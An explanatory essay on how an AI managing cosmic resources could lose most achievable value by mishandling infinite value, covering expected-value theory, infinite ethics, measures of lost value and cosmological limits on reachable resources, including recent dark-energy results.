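# How an AI could lose most of the future's value by mishandling infinite value and unknown physics

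## Expected value, infinite worlds and what an agent can affect

An AI in control of a galaxy would have to decide how to use its billions of stars while giving some probability to the universe being infinite. Infinite quantities disrupt the arithmetic used in ordinary decisions, so an AI that reasoned well about everything else might still waste most of the galaxy's potential value. No AI has been in that position and no experiment reproduces it, so the arguments on both sides rest mainly on philosophy and cosmology.

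### Expected value and value functions

Suppose an AI has two plans for its galaxy, and both involve only finite value. The cautious plan is certain to yield 100 units of value, where a unit can be anything the AI cares about, such as a billion good lives. The ambitious plan has a 30% chance of yielding 500 units and a 70% chance of yielding 10. A plan's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This is 100 for the cautious plan and 0.3 × 500 + 0.7 × 10 = 157 for the ambitious one. An agent that maximises expected value picks the ambitious plan, even though it will probably turn out worse than the cautious one.

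For a plan with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

EV = p₁v(x₁) + p₂v(x₂) + … + pₙv(xₙ)

Here v is the value function, the rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The agent tries to make that number as high as possible on average. Economists and many philosophers call v a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. It also points out that the standard theory cannot assign infinite value to an outcome, because v assigns real numbers and no real number is infinite.

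Suppose one AI values n flourishing galaxies at n, so that each new galaxy adds as much value as the last. Its value function is unbounded, meaning that it has no ceiling. Another AI has a bounded value function, 100n/(n + 1), which gives 50 for one galaxy, 90 for nine and 99 for ninety-nine, and never exceeds 100. Both AIs are offered a choice between one galaxy for certain and a 10% chance of twenty galaxies, with nothing otherwise. The unbounded AI compares 1 with 2 and gambles, while the bounded AI compares 50 with about 9.5 and takes the certain galaxy. If the prize were infinitely many galaxies, the bounded AI could value the prize at its ceiling of 100 and the gamble at 10, and still decline, but the unbounded AI could not assign the prize an ordinary number.

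An unbounded value function can cause trouble even when every outcome is finite. In the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and collects 2ⁿ units if that happens on flip n. There is a one-half chance of 2, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, and there are infinitely many possibilities, so the expected value is infinite. If the payoff is capped at 1,024, the expected value is only 11. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2023) distinguishes such gambles from worlds that are themselves infinite, but notes that both require an agent to compare sums that do not converge to a finite number.

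### Worlds as sums

An infinite universe poses a problem for an agent that adds up value across all of it. On an aggregative view, the value of a world is the sum, or something like the sum, of the values of its parts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set out much of the problem in *Infinite Ethics* (2011), calls a part that can carry value a "location" and lists experiences, acts, persons, lives and regions of space-time as candidates. The best-known aggregative view is classical utilitarianism, which holds that people should produce the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. Most aggregative views are also impartial, so a happy life counts the same whether it happens next door or in a galaxy nobody will ever see.

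Someone who holds an aggregative view cannot easily deny that infinite value is at stake. Bostrom illustrates this with Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an eternity in heaven outweighs every earthly sacrifice. An ordinary person's preferences determine what heaven is worth to them, so they can reply that they do not want it infinitely much. An aggregative view instead calculates a world's value by adding up the value at each location. If infinitely many locations each have at least some minimum positive value, and nothing bad offsets them, the sum is infinite regardless of what anyone prefers. Someone who rejects this result has to reject the view, or at least change how it adds value.

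### Priors and updating on evidence

Whether the AI should care about this depends on how probable it thinks an infinite universe is. A prior is the probability an agent gives a hypothesis before seeing evidence. Updating means raising or lowering that probability according to how well the hypothesis predicted what the agent then observed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI starts out 10% confident that the universe is infinite. It then makes a measurement whose result had a 90% chance of appearing in an infinite universe and a 30% chance in a finite one. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of that result gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for an infinite universe and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for a finite one. The AI's new probability that the universe is infinite is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. The same result from a second independent measurement would raise it to 50%.

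A prior of exactly zero is different because zero times anything is zero, so no measurement could ever change it. *On infinite ethics*, an essay from the blog Hands and Cities, uses this to argue that a reasonable agent should give some probability even to strange physics. In finite problems this advice is nearly harmless, since a hypothesis with a prior of one in a trillion will hardly ever change a decision. But when infinite value is included, a probability of one in a trillion has the same effect as a probability of one half, because either one times infinity is infinity. The essay points out that the problem extends well beyond ethics, since giving any nonzero probability to a tree being infinitely tall makes its expected height infinite.

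### Countable infinity

A set is countably infinite if one can list its members as first, second, third and so on, without end and without leaving any out. Two sets have the same size if their members can be paired one to one. By that test, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers (pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on). *On the infinite* (Paulson 2023) gives the more surprising example that there are as many prime numbers as fractions.

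The mathematician David Hilbert's imaginary hotel shows what this does to addition. The hotel has infinitely many rooms, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, all full. When a new traveller arrives, the manager asks every guest to move up one room, which frees room 1. If a thousand travellers arrive, everyone moves up a thousand rooms. The hotel has taken in a thousand more people, but the new guest list can be paired one to one with the old one, so by the only test of size available, the number of guests hasn't changed.

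Value works the same way if we add it up as we would count guests. If infinitely many people each have a life worth one unit, the total is infinite. Saving a thousand more lives leaves the total at the same infinity, and so does subtracting any finite amount.

Subtracting one infinity from another is worse, because it has no fixed answer. If the manager empties all the even-numbered rooms, infinitely many guests remain. If he empties every room above the fifth, only five remain, though he has sent away equally many people in both cases. This matters because an infinite universe would presumably contain misery as well as joy. Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed positive amount of value, it contains infinitely many parts at least that good and infinitely many at least that bad. The amount has to be fixed because infinitely many values can have a finite sum if they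 shrink fast enough, as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1.

In a canonically infinite world, the net total depends on the order of addition, even when the people and their welfare stay the same. *On infinite ethics* gives the example of a world with infinitely many people at +2 and infinitely many at −1. If the repeating order is +2, −1, the running total climbs without limit. If it is +2, −1, −1, −1, the total falls without limit, and if it is +2, −1, −1, the total cycles through 2, 1 and 0.

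There are also larger infinities. As Paulson explains, Cantor's theorem implies that for every set there is a strictly bigger one. Philosophers working on infinite value have so far dealt almost entirely with countable infinities.

### What an agent can see and what it can affect

The observable universe is the region from which light could have reached us since the Big Bang. The affectable universe, a term proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord, is the region that something starting from Earth now could ever influence. It is much smaller because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies away too fast for even light to catch them. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) gives a radius of 46.4 billion light years for the observable universe and 16.5 billion for the affectable universe. About 20 billion galaxies are still reachable, fewer than 5% of those we can see, and around three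 of them become unreachable each year. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion keeps accelerating, and would need revising if that model proved badly wrong.

The whole universe is everything there is, including whatever lies beyond both spheres. Cosmologists do not know whether it is finite, curving back on itself like the surface of a ball, or infinite. Either way, on the standard model, the AI can affect only a finite region.

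### Three ways infinity can enter a choice

The AI with its galaxy might live in an infinite universe but affect only a finite part of it. If it fills a thousand planets with good lives, infinitely many planets elsewhere are unaffected. Tarsney and Wilkinson think this is, to a good approximation, our own situation. The speed of light limits how far an act's effects can spread, and the heat death of the universe, the distant state in which no usable energy is left, limits how long life as we know it can last.

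On some versions of the standard model, random fluctuations after heat death would go on producing brains, and even whole galaxies, forever. A small act today could alter which of them appear, so almost everything we do might have infinitely many effects. Tarsney and Wilkinson reply that none of these effects is predictable. If a brain has the same tiny chance of appearing at a given place and time whichever plan the AI picks, that brain gives the AI no reason to prefer either plan. Schwitzgebel (2023), however, holds in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* that infinitely many good and bad effects ruin any decision theory that sums all the consequences of an act. Tarsney and Wilkinson do seem right about what an agent has reason to care about, but their reply only helps an agent that compares plans place by place, not one that first computes a grand total for each plan.

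Things change if the AI can cause infinite effects that it can foresee. Perhaps a later technology could create new universes, or complete infinitely many steps of computation in a finite time and so run infinitely many minds. Tarsney and Wilkinson regard such hypotheses as much shakier than the claim that the universe is infinite. But such a technology could matter to the AI's choices even if the AI didn't build it. In one of their examples, an infinite population, each member with a life worth 1, has a 50% chance of existing under one option and a 51% chance under another. The second option adds only 0.01 to the expected value at each location, but there are infinitely many locations, so the expected gain is infinite. By the same reasoning, an AI that slightly improved its civilisation's odds of surviving to develop such a technology would produce an infinite expected gain.

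A choice could also be tied to infinitely many others without causing any of them, because similar decision-makers choose alike. This kind of link between a choice and distant events is called acausal influence. For example, two computers light years apart that run the same program on the same input will give the same output, though no signal passes between them. If the universe is infinite, Schwitzgebel notes, it plausibly contains infinitely many near-duplicates of each of us, and the same reasoning would apply to an AI. An AI deciding how to use its galaxy would then learn something about what infinitely many similar AIs decide about theirs.

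Philosophers disagree about whether acausal influence should count in a decision. Under causal decision theory, as usually understood, an agent considers only what its act would bring about, while under evidential decision theory it considers everything its act would be evidence for. *On infinite ethics* describes a person choosing between a $5,000 donation that will save one life and a family holiday. If infinitely many near-copies of this person face the same choice, then on the evidential theory donating is evidence that infinitely many lives are saved and infinitely many holidays are lost, and it is not obvious how to weigh these against each other. Tarsney and Wilkinson suggest that an agent might face this problem even if it assigns only a small probability to some such theory being correct, provided it treats uncertainty about decision theory in the same way as uncertainty about facts.

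Settling one of these questions does not settle the others. A critic of *On infinite ethics* objected in the comments that even the physical theories that make the universe infinite strongly favour a finite affectable part, so infinities have little bearing on real decisions. The objection is fair for effects an agent causes, at least if known physics is right. But the essay's author replied that it does not rule out acausal influence, because an agent's near-copies can lie far outside the affectable universe. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to objections about cooperating with distant agents, starts from the same distinction. Many people think the universe might as well be small for practical purposes, and the paper argues that this view is no longer safe once noncausal effects count.

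### Three possible errors

An AI could become unable to choose. If it finds that every plan leads to the same infinite total value, it has no reason to prefer a flourishing galaxy to a ruined one, a result that Bostrom calls infinitarian paralysis. It could instead adopt a rule that ranks infinite worlds badly, and then use the galaxy's resources for something of little worth. Or it could leave out of its calculations every exotic possibility, meaning any hypothesis on which the value at stake is infinite or far beyond what known physics lets us reach. *On infinite ethics* describes ignoring infinities as what people mostly do now. Lock-in, the fixing of a goal or rule so firmly that it is unlikely ever to change, could make any of these errors permanent.

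## What it means to lose most value when value may be infinite

Whether an AI has lost most of the achievable value depends on how much was achievable. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill propose a way to measure this. Their measure works well for finite futures but fails for infinite ones, and the possible fixes give different answers about how much value the same decision loses.

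### The best feasible future

Moorhouse and MacAskill rank possible futures from worst to best, weighted by how likely each is. A best feasible future is at least as good as the one at the 99.99th percentile, so the chance of doing better than that point is 1 in 10,000. They give a best feasible future a value of 1, and human extinction with no worthwhile successor a value of 0. A future worth more than 0.9 is near-best, or a "eutopia", and one worth more than 0.5 is mostly-great.

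*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the series that contains the essay, uses gambles to define the numbers in between. A future's value is the probability p at which having that future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives a best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. If a peaceful and prosperous solar system is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, its value is 0.3. That future is missing 70% of the achievable value, even if everyone in it lives well. MacAskill's rough view is that, if humanity survives, we should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible one.

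The essay's main example of a good future that might fall short is "common-sense utopia". In it, a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, on a restored Earth or beyond, with almost no suffering among people, animals or digital minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill list flaws, any one of which could deprive such a world of most of its potential. The population could be far too small. People could ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, misunderstand what makes a life go well, treat digital minds as property, or lock in values that nobody had examined carefully. They could also use the wrong decision theory, or never take seriously the idea that they are in a simulation.

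Moorhouse and MacAskill's list also includes wrong decisions about infinite value. A civilisation could "get the ethics of infinite value wrong", or it could have sound ethics and still miss a chance to create infinite value. They argue that there is often no safe option that most reasonable moral views would regard as great, but they don't say what the right decisions would be.

### Value as a product of factors

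Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future could lose most of its value through one flaw because its value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Suppose a future is scored between 0 and 1 on each of six factors. If the scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

In their simplest model there are N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each has a mean of one half, and the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so the expected value of the future is 2⁻ᴺ. The chance that the product exceeds one half is:

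P(value > ½) = 1 − ½ [1 + ln 2 + (ln 2)²/2! + … + (ln 2)ᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!]

With two factors, the chance is about 15%, which is the share of a unit square where the two coordinates multiply to more than one half. Each further factor adds a term to the bracket and lowers the chance.

| Factors | Expected value | Chance of exceeding 0.5 | Value at the 99.99th percentile | Chance of exceeding half of that |
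|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 15% | 0.99 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.3% | 0.92 | 4.4% |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.56% | 0.79 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.08% | 0.64 | 0.6% |

The last two columns matter because the definition compares a future with the one at the 99.99th percentile, not with a perfect score. With five factors, the future at that percentile scores about 0.64, so a mostly-great future needs about 0.32. The chance of reaching 0.32 is about eight times the chance of reaching 0.5, but still under 1%.

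These percentages follow from the model's assumptions, not from data about civilisations. They depend heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. If all five always had the same score, the value would be that score to the fifth power, and it would exceed one half about 13% of the time instead of 0.08%. Some correlation seems likely, because mistakes about decision theory, simulations and infinite value could all come from reasoning badly about unfamiliar philosophical questions. An AI that avoided one of these mistakes would probably have a better chance of avoiding the others.

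Multiplication also assumes that nothing can make up for a missing factor. If a high score on one factor could offset a low score on another, so that value was the average of the five scores, half of all futures would exceed 0.5. The result also depends on the range of the scores. Even with multiplication, more than four futures in five would exceed 0.5 if the five scores were independent and spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. The model has no negative scores, so it leaves out futures worse than extinction, which makes its results too optimistic in that respect.

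Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds that different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If a group with 30% of the resources uses them in the best way and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the best one. Errors would then lose only part of the possible value, whereas an error by a single AI in control of everything could lose nearly all of it.

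### Why the scale leaves out infinite value

Each factor in the product model has a highest score, but it is hard to say what that score would be for a factor that includes creating infinite value. The same difficulty affects the whole scale.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only moral views that satisfy the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Such a view can compare any two options (completeness). If it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C (transitivity). Mixing two options with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which of the two is better (independence). And if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). Any view that satisfies all four has a value function that gives each outcome a real number and ranks gambles by their expected value.

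Infinite value violates continuity, which requires that when one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and third is exactly as good as the second. Let A be infinitely many flourishing galaxies, B one flourishing galaxy and C extinction. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, works through a case of this kind with values of infinity, 1 and 0. A gamble between A and C has infinite expected value if it has any chance of A, and an expected value of 0 otherwise. Its expected value is never 1, so no such gamble is exactly as good as B.

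If the best feasible future is infinitely better than a flourishing galaxy, that galaxy has no place on the scale from 0 to 1. Its value has to be greater than 0, because it is better than extinction, but smaller than every positive real number. No real number meets both conditions, and rounding the value down to 0 would make the galaxy no better than extinction.

One could give up continuity instead. The philosopher Alan Hájek, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, has argued that rational preferences need not satisfy it. But the axioms justify using gambles to measure a future's value, so anyone who gives up continuity needs another way to define half of the achievable value.

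The 99.99th percentile causes a different problem, because a small change in a tiny probability can switch the verdict from no loss to total loss. Suppose futures with infinite value have a combined probability of 1 in 20,000. The percentile then falls on a finite future, and missing out on infinite value doesn't count as a loss. If their combined probability is 1 in 5,000, the best feasible future has infinite value, and every finite future counts as a total loss because its value is negligible in comparison.

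MacAskill means the probabilities assigned by an observer who is much better informed than we are but still can't predict how chaotic processes will turn out. Such an observer would presumably know whether physics allows infinite value. An AI might not know, so by this standard it could lose nearly all value without being able to tell.

Comparing two infinite futures directly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an AI could make galaxies 1, 2, 3 and so on flourish forever, but helps only the even-numbered ones. Counting the galaxies in order suggests that it achieved half of what it could have. But each galaxy it helped can be paired with one from the full list (2 with 1, 4 with 2, 6 with 3 and so on) with none left over, which suggests that it achieved as much as if it had helped them all. The fraction it achieved is infinity divided by infinity, which, like infinity minus infinity, has no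 definite value.

Some number systems do give infinite numbers definite ratios. In *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, Herzberg (2011) uses one such system, the hyperreal numbers, to establish a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem that allows infinite utilities. On a hyperreal scale, half of an infinite amount is less than the whole. But someone still has to choose which infinite number to assign to each world, and for the galaxies that choice again depends on how they are counted.

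### Three measures of the same loss

Suppose an AI controls all reachable resources, and using all of them well for ordinary flourishing has a value of 1. The AI could spend 1% of them trying to create new universes that would hold infinitely many good lives. The attempt has a one in a million chance of succeeding (a number invented for this example), and the AI decides never to try.

One way to measure the loss is to treat the exotic gain as finite but enormous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar repair to Pascal's wager, in which heaven is worth a huge finite amount and ordinary arithmetic works again. If success is worth a trillion, the attempt has an expected value of about 0.99 + 1,000,000, while not trying is worth 1. By not trying, the AI keeps about a millionth of the expected value it could have had, which is close to a total loss. But the trillion was also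 invented, and the method gives no way to choose the number. If success is worth only 1,000, the attempt has an expected value of 0.991 and the AI was right not to try. The break-even point is about 10,000, and not trying loses more than half of the achievable expected value only if success is worth more than about a million.

A bounded value function removes the need to choose a number for infinity. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a family of such functions, which add up everyone's wellbeing and then apply a bounded, rising function to the total. Suppose that function is 9x/(9x + 1), where x is the total and ordinary flourishing with all reachable resources gives x = 1. That outcome is worth 0.9. Because value can't exceed 1, even an infinite success could add at most 0.1, and a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth 0.0000001. Giving up 1% of the resources for that chance would lose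 about 0.0009, so the AI was right not to try. Even if the attempt had used no resources, refusing it would have lost only 0.0000001 in expected value.

That result depends on where the ceiling is. If using every reachable resource well got the AI only a millionth of the way to the ceiling, refusing to try would lose about half of the achievable value. The ceiling must also apply to the difference the AI makes rather than to the universe's total value, because an infinite universe already full of good lives might leave the AI with nothing to add.

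The remaining measure uses only the probability of getting the infinite good. Bartha discusses the philosopher George Schlesinger's principle that when two acts offer different chances of the same prize, we should prefer the act with the higher chance. A 99.9999% chance of an infinite prize and a 0.0001% chance both have infinite expected value, but hardly anyone would hesitate to choose the first. Under a stronger version from Golding, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, we should choose the act with the highest chance of infinite value, whatever finite values are at stake.

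By this measure, the AI that refuses to try has lost all of the available probability. If it only delays the attempt, and the delay lowers the chance from 1 in a million to 0.8 in a million, it has lost 20%. The enormous-number measure approaches the same answers as the number grows. Suppose the exotic gain is worth H, and two acts have finite values a and b and chances p and q of achieving that gain. The ratio of their expected values is (a + pH)/(b + qH). As H increases, a and b matter less, and the ratio approaches p/q.

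Some philosophers object that Schlesinger's principle is ad hoc. Bartha tries to justify it by comparing outcomes through ratios of utility instead of assigning each outcome a number. A more serious difficulty is fanaticism, the willingness to give up any finite good for any chance of an infinite one, however small. On Golding's version, an AI should sacrifice 20 billion flourishing galaxies to raise the chance of infinite value from one in a million to 1.1 in a million. The measure also needs extra rules when some infinite outcomes are better than others, or when trying for infinite value could create infinite suffering.

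Avoiding this kind of loss might not take many resources. MacAskill points out that a civilisation trying to maximise its chance of infinite value would explore the most promising routes first, so additional resources would help less and less. If so, an AI that spent the first 1% of its resources on such research and the rest on ordinary flourishing might keep most of the achievable chance of infinite value. MacAskill adds that this would still require a very specific and unusual aim, which a civilisation could easily lack.

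An AI unsure which measure is right can't simply average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three moral views, each one-third likely to be correct. One is unbounded and gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001, while the other two are bounded and give it 0.8. The average is 0.533, so common-sense utopia barely counts as mostly-great. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views, and other ways of comparing the views give very different answers. On the methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find most plausible, more is at stake if the unbounded view is true, so it should count for more. *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that giving more weight to views with higher stakes can go wrong. If each more extreme hypothesis about the best use of resources has stakes that rise faster than its probability falls, the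 expected value may have no finite limit, as in the St. Petersburg game.

### Whether a wonderful finite future is a loss

Many people would call common-sense utopia a triumph, whatever else was possible. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best possible future and otherwise ends in extinction in a few hundred years. Their intuition strongly favours the guarantee. Strictly speaking, this shows only that they intuitively value common-sense utopia at more than 0.1. To count it as mostly-great, one would also have to prefer it to a fair coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction.

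*Beyond Existential Risk* reports a related intuition, that no possible future is good enough to justify giving up common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If we judge gambles by expected value and set the value of extinction at 0, this means that no future is worth more than a thousand times as much as common-sense utopia. Someone who holds firmly to that judgement has therefore ruled out infinite value.

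Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that a common-sense utopia would be wonderful in absolute terms, but they think the intuition that it is close to the best possible future is probably mistaken. They point out that most people since the rise of agriculture have lived in societies with grave moral wrongs, such as slavery, that often weren't obvious even to the victims. They also find it hard to construct a plausible value function on which common-sense utopia is nearly as good as possible. If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way achieves only one 20-billionth of the feasible value.

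A low ceiling on value can make a future hard to get right in another way. Suppose one solar system of good lives gets more than halfway to the ceiling, and an equal amount of suffering gets more than halfway to a matching floor. If the value function converts the amounts of good and bad into bounded values separately and then adds them, a civilisation spread across 10²² stars falls below half the maximum value when it uses just one star's resources for something bad. Subtracting the bad from the good before the conversion avoids this. But then, if galaxies of joy exactly cancel out a million galaxies of misery, adding one pleasant solar system makes the whole future mostly-great.

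None of this means an AI should gamble common-sense utopia away. MacAskill notes that someone can believe a gamble has more value and still think it wrong to take. A person could therefore approve of an AI that chose common-sense utopia and still believe that most of the achievable value was lost.

The argument in *No Easy Eutopia* is more convincing for finite losses than for infinite ones. If 20 billion galaxies stand empty, we can describe the lives that might have filled them. But under the lost-probability measure, an AI that passed up a one in a million chance of infinite value would have caused a total loss, even if it filled all those galaxies with excellent lives. The paper gives no reason to prefer that measure to one that puts a ceiling on value, under which the AI would have lost almost nothing.

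## What physics leaves open about reachable resources and other universes

The one-in-a-million chance of creating new universes was invented, and nobody can yet estimate the real chance. Cosmologists can say much more about what an AI could reach without new physics, but they assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, and recent measurements have cast some doubt on that.

### Whether space is infinite

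The best clue to whether space is infinite is its curvature. In a positively curved space, the three-dimensional counterpart of a ball's surface, the angles of a huge triangle add up to more than 180 degrees and the total volume is finite. The angles add up to exactly 180 degrees in a flat space and to less in a negatively curved one, and the simplest spaces of both kinds are infinite. Cosmologists measure curvature using the cosmic microwave background, radiation that has travelled freely since the universe was about 380,000 years old. They calculate the true size of its warm and cool patches and compare it with how large the patches appear in the sky to infer the curvature.

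Space looks very flat by this test. The best measurements could detect a curvature that contributed about 0.2% to the equation for the expansion rate. A positive curvature of that strength would make the universe finite, but with about 1,600 times the volume of the part we can observe. A weaker positive curvature would make it even larger.

No measurement can show that the curvature of space is exactly zero, because every measurement has a margin of error. A flat space can also be finite if it joins up with itself, like a video game screen where a ship that exits on the right reappears on the left. Astronomers have searched the background radiation for the repeated patterns that a small universe like this would produce and have found none, but a large one would leave no visible trace. So an AI could never confirm by measurement that space is infinite, though it might one day find strong evidence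 that space is finite.

Theory doesn't settle whether the universe is infinite either. Many cosmologists think that a burst of extremely fast expansion, called inflation, came before the hot Big Bang. Inflation would have stretched space until it looked flat, whether it was finite or infinite. In many versions of the theory, inflation never stops everywhere at once and keeps producing new regions like ours forever, but nobody has found a way to confirm this. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a philosophy paper about choice under uncertainty, uses a probability distribution for the size of the universe that gives substantial probability to enormous sizes. It also acknowledges that the universe "may well be *infinite*".

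### Why an agent's reach is finite on the standard model

Imagine a map that stretches along with space, so that distant galaxies stay at fixed points on it. As the expansion goes on, a beam of light crosses this map more and more slowly. According to Ord, large distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. The beam will then cover half as much of the map in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before, and its progress will be a sum like 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2. The general formula for the distance on the map that a signal sent now can ever cover is:

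χ = c ∫ dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future

Here c is the speed of light and a(t) is the scale factor, the size of cosmic distances at time t compared with today. In the standard cosmological model the integral is finite, so only about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

An AI would probably reach fewer than that. Spacecraft that averaged a tenth of the speed of light would cover a tenth of the distance and so a thousandth of the volume, or about 20 million galaxies. Ord estimates that a delay of a million years would reduce the number of reachable galaxies by about 0.02%, a delay of a billion years by 20%, and a delay of ten billion years by 80%. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain reachable.

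A civilisation could try to gather distant matter before the expansion of the universe separated it, using some of the matter as fuel. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) estimates that it might keep 35% of the reachable mass this way, or only 7.7% if its colonies had first spread out at the speed of light. According to the paper, even an advanced civilisation probably could not change the expansion rate.

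The other limit is entropy. Any computer that corrects its errors has to erase information, and erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat proportional to the temperature. In a universe with accelerating expansion, the edge of the affectable region gives off faint radiation, so nothing can stay colder than about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. If an AI could turn the entire mass of the Milky Way and its surroundings, about 3 × 10⁴² kilograms, into usable energy, it could erase about 10¹¹² bits at that temperature.

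### Whether dark energy is constant

Dark energy is the name for whatever makes the universe's expansion accelerate. In the standard cosmological model, its density stays constant as space expands. Physicists describe dark energy with w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If the density is constant, w = −1. If w is above −1, dark energy thins out as space expands.

The strongest evidence that dark energy changes over time comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a telescope survey in Arizona that maps galaxies in three dimensions. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart. DESI measures how large that distance looks in different eras to work out how fast space was expanding. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (March 2025) reported that the first three years of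 data pointed towards changing dark energy.

The strength of the evidence that dark energy changes over time depends on which other data are combined with DESI's. *Study of dynamical dark energy* (2026) reports 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which sample of exploding stars is used, and notes that the highest figure has since fallen to about 3. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a 3-sigma discrepancy about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually want 5 sigma, or about one in 1.7 million, before they announce a discovery.

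The Dark Energy Survey, which uses a different telescope in Chile, provides a partly independent check. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, combined the survey's supernovae, galaxy maps and measurements of how matter bends light with DESI's distances and the microwave background. They found a 3.0-sigma departure from constant dark energy. Leaving out one kind of evidence at a time gave between 2.3 and 3.2 sigma, with 2.6 when supernovae were left out. No single dataset seems to account for the whole effect, but the evidence is still weak by the standards of physics.

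Abbott and colleagues model w as w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), with best values of w₀ = −0.82 and wₐ = −0.63. On these values, w was about −1.14 when cosmic distances were 50% of today's, rose past −1 when they were 71% of today's, and is −0.82 now. Dark energy would have grown denser for a time and then begun to thin out. The simplest theories of changing dark energy don't allow w to cross −1, so if these values are right, the explanation must be more complicated.

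Cosmologists disagree about what to conclude from the DESI result. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, says she is very convinced by it. George Efstathiou of Cambridge is more than 99.99% sure that the DESI team's interpretation is wrong. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) argues that even if the expansion did depart from the standard model, measurements of the expansion alone can't show whether dark energy is changing or gravity works differently from how Einstein described it.

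DESI has finished its planned five-year map of 47 million galaxies and quasars, and the first dark energy results from it are expected in 2027, according to UKRI's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring*. The European space telescope Euclid will provide another check, but the cosmology blogger telescoper (2026), in *Euclid DR1-Foundation*, expects no official cosmology results from Euclid's first main data release before mid-2027.

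### How a change would alter what is reachable

The threshold w = −1/3 matters more for an AI's reach than w = −1. If the dominant ingredient of the universe has w below −1/3, the integral for χ is finite, and otherwise it grows without limit. Today's estimate of −0.82 is well below that threshold. Extending the formula of Abbott and colleagues into the future would bring w to −1/3 in roughly 10 billion years, once cosmic distances had grown by another 77%, but the formula is a convenient summary of the past and nobody has good reason to trust it that far ahead.

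*Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) describes three possible fates for the universe. Dark energy might regain its strength and eventually tear everything apart, which would reduce what an AI could reach and how long it had. Dark energy might instead fade towards zero without becoming negative, and expansion would continue forever. Or its density might become negative and make the universe collapse.

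If dark energy faded away completely, matter would control the expansion again. On a map that stretches with the universe, the distance a signal had travelled would grow roughly as the cube root of time, so the volume it could reach would grow roughly in proportion to time. In the long run, an AI that kept going for ten times as long would reach about ten times as many galaxies. In an infinite universe, it could keep reaching new galaxies forever, but at any given date it would have reached only finitely many.

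A collapse would instead give the AI a deadline. Luu, Qiu and Tye propose in *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) that dark energy consists of a slowly changing field and a negative constant. The field is currently stronger, so the expansion accelerates, but the negative constant takes over as the field weakens. With their best-fit numbers, the expansion stops in about 11 billion years, when distances are 1.69 times what they are now, and the universe ends in a "big crunch" about 20 billion years from today. On the standard model, new stars keep forming for at least a trillion years, so this crunch would remove at least about 98% of the time in which stars still form.

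The 20-billion-year figure is far from established. The data leave the size of the negative constant very uncertain, and they also fit a version of the model where the constant is zero and the universe expands forever. Luu and colleagues also relied on the 4.2-sigma result, which has since weakened.

### Sandberg and Manheim's limit on value

Finite reach doesn't by itself prove that an agent's choices involve only finite value, since someone might attach infinite value to a finite thing. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) try to rule this out by assuming that we should care about what our decisions cause, that known physics is broadly right, and that anyone who values anything is a physical being.

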